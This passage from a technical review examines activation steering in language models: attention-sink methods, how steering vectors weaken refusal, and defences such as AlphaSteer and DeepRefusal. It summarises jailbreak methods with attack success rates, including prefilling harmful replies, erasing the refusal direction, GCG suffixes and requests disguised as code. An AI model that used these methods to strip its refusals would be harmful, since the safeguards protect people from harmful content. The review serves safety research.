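Luo and colleagues select focus tokens by attention alone, so a strong attention sink must be a focus token. They do not discuss sinks or exclude the first token. If the first token receives more than 80% of a head's attention, it is the only focus token, and every other token belongs to the tail. This could be common in the model they tested. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average.

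Moving attention from focus to tail tokens activates such a head. SKOP may therefore preserve reasoning partly by keeping dormant heads dormant, as well as by keeping attention on informative words.

Three of their findings are consistent with this. A few directions account for most of $\Sigma$, as would happen if many of the key differences involved the same sink key. The average difference between focus and tail keys is large enough to matter, so they did not subtract it when calculating $\Sigma$. SKOP also worked reasonably well when they calculated $\Sigma$ from only one kind of text, such as mathematics, which fits because a sink's key hardly changes from text to text. But informative words could also have keys with a common structure, so these findings don't establish that sinks are responsible.

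Luo and colleagues could distinguish between the two explanations by excluding the first token from the focus tokens. If SKOP then lost most of its benefit, protecting the sink would be an important part of how it works. The pizza example fits both explanations. The model might have ignored the price because its attention moved away from that number, or because newly active heads added irrelevant content.

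### Why the two results are compatible

Cheng and colleagues found that steering hardly needs to change attention, while Luo and colleagues found that it works by changing attention, but they edited different parts of the model. A vector added to the residual stream reaches the queries, keys, values and feed-forward layers, so it can still steer through the values when the attention weights are frozen. A vector added only to the queries can affect that layer's output only by changing the attention weights, so freezing them in every layer would remove its effect completely.

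Luo and colleagues' derivation also helps explain why residual-stream steering changes attention less than one might expect. They consider adding a vector to the normalised input of an attention layer, which shifts every key by the same amount. For a given query, this shift changes all scores equally and softmax cancels it, so the vector can alter the attention weights only by changing the query.

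When steering is applied to the residual stream, this cancellation should fail at a massive activation. Normalisation reduces the vector at the sink to almost nothing, so steering shifts the keys of ordinary tokens while barely changing the sink's. This could raise or lower the scores of ordinary tokens relative to the sink, making some heads more active and others less. This is another inference from the formulas. The small loss when Cheng and colleagues froze attention suggests that such changes contribute little to refusal steering, at least in the layers and models they tested.

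Those changes could still harm other abilities. Cheng and colleagues' frozen-attention test measured refusal and compliance, not reasoning. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, steering in the residual stream reduced Llama's GSM8K score from 75.2 to 14.0, but it is unknown how much of that loss came from changes in attention. Repeating the test with frozen attention weights would show how much. If most of the accuracy returned, developers could steer through the values and keep the original attention pattern, although they would have to run the model twice at each step.

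### Changing how much attention the first token receives

Other methods treat the first token as a control in its own right. *ZeroTuning* (2026) multiplies a head's attention to the first token by a factor $\gamma$ (unrelated to the normalisation weights) and then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one again:

$$a'_1 = \frac{\gamma a_1}{\gamma a_1 + 1 - a_1}, \qquad a'_j = \frac{a_j}{\gamma a_1 + 1 - a_1} \quad (j > 1)$$

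If the first token normally receives 80% of the attention, multiplying its weight by 4 and rescaling all the weights to sum to 1 raises its share to 94%. Multiplying by 0.3 instead lowers it to 55%. The ratio between the weights of any two other tokens stays the same. According to *ZeroTuning*, larger factors flatten attention over the other tokens, which helps with tasks that depend on the whole text, such as judging the tone of a film review. Smaller factors sharpen it, which helps when the answer depends on a particular passage.

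The no-op account suggests a simpler description, in which ZeroTuning only rescales the output of each head it edits. If the first token's value is zero, the head's output is a weighted sum over the other tokens, and ZeroTuning multiplies all of those weights by the same number. A factor of 4 shrinks the output to 29% of its size and a factor of 0.3 makes it 2.3 times as large, but its direction stays the same. Any change in which words the model attends to would then have to arise in later layers.

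Raising attention to the first token improves results for some heads, while lowering it improves results for others. ZeroTuning therefore sorts the heads into these two groups and adjusts only one group. It chooses the adjustment factor that gives the highest accuracy on labelled examples or, without labels, the most certain next-token predictions.

### Writing information into the first token

*SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) tried to use the sink to keep a model's instructions available throughout a long reply. Heads keep attending to the first token as the reply grows, so information stored there should remain accessible. The paper first tried replacing that token's value vectors with an average of the prompt's embeddings or, for questions about images, of the image features. This made the model produce meaningless text.

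The no-op account predicts this failure. If the replacement has an ordinary norm, all the dormant heads start writing it at every position. Fesser and colleagues saw a similar disruption in DINOv2 when they gave a low-norm sink an ordinary token's value.

Liu and colleagues then blended the information into the first token's residual-stream vector instead, which improved results. According to the earlier derivation, the added information should nearly vanish after normalisation wherever that token has a massive activation. The benefit may come from layers where it has no massive activation, or very small changes to its vector may be enough. In the final version, the first token uses attention to select information from the prompt at every fifth layer.

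This version reportedly improves Llama 3.1 8B's performance on SQuAD2.0 by 21.6%. SQuAD2.0 is a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, so the improvement could come from better abstention, better answers, or both.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, proposed a simpler method. At one chosen layer, while the model reads the prompt, BOS Summary lifts the causal mask for the first token only, so that this token can attend to later ones. Its attention output at that layer changes from its own value to a weighted average over the whole prompt:

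$$\mathrm{output}_1 = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{1j}\, v_j$$

where $T$ is the length of the prompt. The model adds this to the first token's vector in the usual way, and later tokens can read the result throughout the reply. All other tokens keep the normal mask, and the method needs no training.

Zhu and colleagues compared the three methods on four models that process both images and text. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks. All the methods used the same step-by-step reasoning prompt.

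| Model | Prompt alone | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 77.3% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.0% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.7% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 73.9% |

BOS Summary improved every model, but by less than two percentage points. ZeroTuning and SinkTrack helped only one of the four models. The factors Zhu and colleagues tried for ZeroTuning included 1.0, which leaves the model unchanged, so ZeroTuning's losses may reflect a poor choice of factor or differences between runs. They tried no factor above 1.5, although *ZeroTuning* gives examples with a factor of 4.

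The comparison also casts doubt on SinkTrack's larger gains. On M3CoT, a test of reasoning about images, Liu and colleagues reported that SinkTrack raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 44.1% with step-by-step prompting to 66.9%. Zhu and colleagues tested the same model and got 63.0% with step-by-step prompting alone and 62.7% with SinkTrack. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

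After the BOS Summary edit, the first token attracted less attention and the words of the prompt attracted more. This would be expected if a sink depends on a nearly constant vector, because the edit makes the first token's vector vary with the prompt. Accuracy may have improved because later tokens use the information stored in the first token, or because heads attend more to the prompt when the sink is weaker. Zhu and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by filling the first token with a summary of an unrelated prompt. If accuracy still improved, the weaker sink would be the more likely cause.

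## Steering that weakens refusal, and training that makes refusal harder to remove

Developers steer models for many purposes unrelated to safety, such as changing the style or format of a reply. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that this can make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Even steering in random directions had this effect.

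### Random directions and harmless features

Korznikov and colleagues tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. Without steering, the models complied with none of them. A separate language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe. People checked 100 of the replies it labelled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels.

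The researchers set each vector's length as a multiple of the average activation length at the chosen layer. They added the vector to every token except special ones such as the start token, which is the usual attention sink. Steering can therefore weaken refusal without directly editing the sink. Skipping the special tokens also made the replies more coherent. This would be expected if disturbing the sink does broad damage, but the experiment did not test the start token separately from the other special tokens.

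To find where models are most vulnerable, the researchers steered them with 1,000 random directions on one request about making a bomb. Llama 3.1 8B was most vulnerable at layer 16, halfway through the model, and much less so in later layers. With vectors twice as long as the average activation, it complied in 18% of cases. Falcon3-7B peaked at 3% with vectors three quarters as long as the average, because stronger steering made its replies incoherent.

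They then tested all 100 requests at a moderate strength, which lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU by less than 1%. Averaged over 1,000 random directions, Llama complied with 4.6% of the requests and Qwen2.5 7B with 3.8%. Llama's rate was 13% for fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content and economic harm. Of the 1,000 directions, 387 made Llama comply with at least five requests.

Steering with sparse-autoencoder features for harmless concepts carried a similar risk. Of 1,000 features tested in Llama, 817 made it comply with at least one request and 353 with at least five. The most effective included features for modal verbs and brand identity, and the strongest made Llama comply with 35 requests. The average compliance rate was again 4.6%, but this isn't a direct comparison because the researchers added the features at layer 19 and the random vectors at layer 16. In the test with one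 request, which used identical conditions for both, features produced 1 to 4 percentage points more compliance than random vectors.

A feature that made the model comply with one request often failed on others, so a developer can't establish that a vector is safe by testing it on a few harmful requests. Korznikov and colleagues also showed that someone able to steer a model could deliberately amplify the effect, roughly quadrupling compliance on average.

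### Why an unrelated vector can weaken refusal

The 30 most harmful features were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.027, and if anything pointed slightly towards refusal. These vectors therefore probably don't weaken refusal by pointing away from that direction. Korznikov and colleagues propose that steering disrupts the nonlinear computations in early and middle layers that produce a refusal. This fits the finding that those layers are more vulnerable to steering, but the researchers did not identify the computations. Steering can also reroute attention, which they did not measure.

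Normalisation may contribute, as in the oversized steering of Gemma. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and three quarters as long, normalisation would then shrink everything else, including any signal that the request is harmful, to 80% of its usual size. Some requests might then fall below the threshold for refusal. However, almost every random vector of that length would cause the same shrinkage, so the shrinkage can't explain why different vectors work on different requests.

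The refusal direction predicts the effect of steering much better for vectors that represent behaviours. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, and measured how quickly the attack success rate rose with steering strength. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

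With a simple jailbreak that specifies how the reply begins, a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on attack success in five of the six models. In the smallest model, it explained only 2%. For Qwen2.5 32B, the fitted line implies that lowering the cosine by 0.1 raises attack success by a further 19 points per unit of steering strength. The line was steeper in larger Qwen models, which Li and colleagues interpret as greater sensitivity. But it could also be steeper because the steering vectors in those models are longer, since cosine similarity doesn't measure length.

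To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each steering vector before using it. This typically reduced the change in attack success by only 15% to 25%, so the cosine can predict a vector's effect even though most of that effect persists without that component. They suggest that the remaining vector overlaps with other directions involved in refusal, or that later layers recreate the component they removed.

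These results are compatible with the near-zero cosines in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so the cosine can't explain much of the difference in their effects. It can explain more for behaviour vectors, which overlap more with the refusal direction.

### Steering for compliance and formatting

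*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two kinds of steering that a developer might use in a product. One vector was meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, and the other made models reply in JSON, a structured data format. Both came from harmless data, and the researchers tested them on the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

The compliance vector lowered Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but raised its attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. This vector is the reverse of one that promotes refusal, so some loss of safety is unsurprising. The JSON vector's effect on Llama 2 7B is more informative. It raised the share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74%, but also raised the attack success rate from zero to 11.5%.

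Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that rewrites harmful requests succeeded on 77% of them against unsteered Llama 2, 95% with the compliance vector, and 89% with the JSON vector. The attacker needed no access to the steering.

Xiong and colleagues compared next-token probabilities with and without steering and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the reply. They also mapped the activations with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and found that steering moved about 60% of harmful prompts into the area occupied by harmless ones. This is weaker evidence, because t-SNE distorts distances and because the share was nearly the same for both vectors, although the compliance vector did more harm.

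### Repairing a steering vector

Removing the known refusal direction restores little safety, so Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used optimisation to find a better direction to remove from the steering vector. They wanted its removal to restore refusals of harmful requests and preserve the intended change in behaviour, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average attack success rate, then the worst case, across three steered behaviours and several kinds of attack.

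| Steering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5%, 43.5% | 9.0%, 20.6% | 1.5%, 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0%, 63.5% | 26.8%, 59.5% | 12.5%, 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6%, 61.4% | 18.8%, 35.9% | 10.8%, 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7%, 29.5% | 7.5%, 20.3% | 2.3%, 8.3% |

The method also worked on kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm comes from a separable component of the steering vector. The geometry allows another explanation, because removing a learned direction can also add something new. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the learned direction is (0.8, −0.6). Removing that direction gives

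$$(1, 0) - 0.8 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)$$

The repaired vector has a second component that the original lacked. If that component promotes refusal, the repaired vector makes the model safer by adding refusal as well as by removing harm. This would explain why both steered Qwen models became safer than the unsteered ones. The repaired vector is still useful because it steers the behaviour with much less risk, but the result doesn't establish that the original vector contained a distinct harmful part.

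### Steering only when a condition is met

Researchers also use steering to strengthen refusal. Adding the refusal direction to every prompt makes models refuse harmless requests too, so Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add it only when the activations match a condition vector $c$. With $v$ as the refusal vector, their rule is

$$h \rightarrow h + f\,\alpha v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

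where $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $c$. Suppose that $c$ is (1, 0) and the threshold $\theta$ is 0.5. An activation of (3, 4) has a projection of (3, 0) and a cosine of 0.6, so the method steers. An activation of (1, 4) has a cosine of only 0.24, so the method leaves it alone. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function to the projection, and in some layers they steer when the cosine falls below the threshold instead.

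Lee and colleagues calculated a condition vector for harm from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired with harmless instructions. They then used a search to choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. Developers can combine conditions, for example to refuse requests about hate speech or adult content. They can also reverse a condition, for example to refuse everything except legal questions. Lee and colleagues report that the method makes models refuse harmful prompts while still answering most harmless ones.

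The method depends on the condition vector distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it misclassifies a harmless prompt as harmful, the model receives the full refusal vector.

### Steering in the null space of harmless activations

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the on–off switch with a matrix $\Delta$ that calculates a different steering vector for each activation:

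$$h \rightarrow h + \lambda \Delta h$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength. The matrix should turn harmless activations into zero and harmful ones into the refusal vector $r$. If the columns of $H_b$ are harmless activations and those of $H_m$ are harmful ones, this means

$$\Delta H_b = 0, \qquad \Delta H_m \approx R$$

where every column of $R$ is $r$. The first condition holds if every row of $\Delta$ lies in the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of vectors perpendicular to all of them.

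For a small example, suppose that the harmless activations are (1, 1) and (3, 3), the harmful one is (3, 1) and the refusal vector is (0, 4). The null space consists of multiples of (1, −1). The matrix

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rows in that null space. It maps (1, 1) and (3, 3) to (0, 0), and maps (3, 1) to (0, 4). With $\lambda = 1$, the harmless activations stay the same and the harmful one becomes (3, 5).

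The guarantee covers only activations like those in the harmless sample. A new harmless prompt at (2, 1.9) gets a small push of (0, 0.2), but an unusual one at (5, 3) gets the full refusal vector. Real activations also vary slightly in almost every direction, so an exact null space may not exist. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions in which the harmless activations are smallest as the null space. They then fit the matrix to the harmful examples by least squares, with a penalty on large values.

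They tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful requests. The table also shows the share of safe XSTest questions that the models answered and the models' accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Steering | Attacks defeated | XSTest answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
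| | Conditional | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| | Conditional | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| | Conditional | 73.0% | 76.4% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

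AlphaSteer defeated most attacks with little loss on harmless tasks. It did worst against cipher jailbreaks in Llama, defeating 63%. Conditional steering failed on every mathematics problem, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to the condition misclassifying them as malicious. A condition can therefore fail badly on unfamiliar prompts, although a different threshold might have prevented this failure. Sheng and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and did not test larger models or reasoning models.

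*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports less favourable results for AlphaSteer. The paper's own method, which adjusts the steering strength for each token, achieved a better trade-off between safety and MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer in three models. AlphaSteer's performance fell most in Qwen2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss.

Attention sinks could also cause this method to change activations on harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues calculate the null space from the last token of each prompt, but a first token with a massive activation has a much longer vector that points in a different direction. Applying $\Delta$ to that token too could therefore change it a lot. Excluding the first token would avoid this.

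### Safety training and the first few tokens

Steering may weaken refusal so easily because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma at each position of a harmful reply. The differences were concentrated in the first few tokens, so the researchers call this kind of alignment shallow.

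The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ splits into two parts:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

The first part covers the opening $k$ tokens and the second covers the rest. Training can make a model safe on ordinary requests by changing only the first part, because a reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

Suppose a model opens 99% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and 90% of the other replies comply. The attack success rate is then 0.9%. If steering reduces refusal openings to 60%, the rate rises to 36%, even if the share of other replies that comply stays at 90%. The early changes that Xiong and colleagues measured fit this account.

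In a prefilling attack, someone writes the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that this raised the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B from 2.4% to 86.8%. The attack became more effective as they lengthened the prefilled text.

The opening of a reply doesn't always determine the rest. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, some steered replies began with a safety disclaimer and then gave the harmful content. Kazei's steered Qwen model also often answered after a typical refusal opening.

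A model can also recognise harm after it has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of replies. The activations at these tokens separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly than the activations at the reply's own tokens did, and the separation improved as the replies got longer. Shallow alignment therefore seems to be partly a failure to act on information the model still has.

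As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Another remedy is to change the order of training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with ordinary preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The model trained in stages suppressed unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, and it resisted prefilling attacks better.

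### Training a model to refuse without the refusal direction

A model that can refuse at any point in a reply may still depend on one internal direction. Xie and colleagues therefore developed DeepRefusal, which randomly erases the refusal direction while training the model to refuse. At layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the activation becomes

$$h \rightarrow h - Q_\ell\, M_{\ell,t}\,(\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$$

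$Q_\ell$ and $M_{\ell,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The method erases the direction only when both are 1, which happens a quarter of the time with $p = 0.5$. The method resembles attention head dropout, which spreads safety across heads, but it removes a direction instead of whole heads. During training, the model has to refuse even when part of its usual refusal signal is missing.

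The training data also includes harmful requests followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply and then a refusal. Xie and colleagues used 2,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary ones, plus 500 to discourage unnecessary refusals. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU. The table shows attack success rates before and after training.

| Model | Refusal direction erased | Start of reply prefilled | GCG suffix | Request disguised as code |
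|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% → 0.2% | 86.8% → 0.4% | 24% → 2% | 87.1% → 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% → 36.9% | 30.1% → 0% | 34% → 6% | 49.0% → 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% → 0% | 17.5% → 0% | 46% → 0% | 89.6% → 0% |
| Mistral 7B | | 95.8% → 0.2% | 82% → 8% | 86.5% → 73.5% |

For the first column, Xie and colleagues recalculated the refusal direction after training, so the protection isn't limited to the direction they had erased. Llama 3 also resisted attacks based on perpendicular and representationally independent directions, which were constructed using Wollschläger and colleagues' methods. Its earlier dependence on the refusal direction evidently came from its training, since a version of the same model can refuse without that direction. Llama 2 kept much of that dependence.

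Comparing different versions of the training for Llama 3 shows that the two parts of DeepRefusal protect against different attacks:

| Training | Refusal direction erased | Start of reply prefilled |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Random erasure | 0% | 83.7% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Training on harmful openings hardly reduced the model's dependence on the refusal direction, and random erasure did not protect against prefilling. Shallow alignment and dependence on a single direction are therefore separate weaknesses, at least in this model.

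The probability of erasure during training, $p$, also matters. In the same set of tests, erasing the refusal direction after training gave an attack success rate of 73.5% at $p = 0.3$ and 3.3% at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.3$, the method erases the direction only 9% of the time, so the model can perhaps rely on places where the signal survives. An attack that erases the direction everywhere removes the signal from those places too.

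### The costs and limits of this training

Stronger erasure made the model refuse more harmless requests. On 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Llama 3 refused 20% with $p = 0$, 28.5% with $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% with $p = 1$. Xie and colleagues give no rates for the original models, so the overall increase is unknown. The examples meant to discourage unnecessary refusals did not include the test prompts but came from the same two collections, so refusal rates could be higher on less familiar prompts.

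Llama 3's MMLU score barely changed, but its GSM8K score fell from 75.4 to 72.4, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.27, so random erasure accounts for only part of that drop.

DeepRefusal was least successful against requests disguised as code in Mistral, where 73.5% of the attacks still worked. Circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the activations behind harmful replies, reduced this to 15.4%. As with cipher jailbreaks, the model may not detect that the disguised request is harmful.

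The results also depend on details of the method. When Xie and colleagues erased a separate direction for each layer, or recalculated the direction during training, erasing the refusal direction after training once again made Llama 3 comply with more than 75% of harmful requests. They found that a recalculated direction was unstable and often failed to control refusal.

The DeepRefusal experiments did not include attacks that fine-tune the model, so the method may offer little protection against someone who can change the weights. They also did not include steering for unrelated purposes. Random vectors can weaken refusal even when they are almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so a model that still refuses after that direction is erased may still be weakened accidentally by other steering. Repeating the experiments from *The Rogue Scalpel* on a model trained with DeepRefusal would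 show whether the protection extends to ordinary steering.
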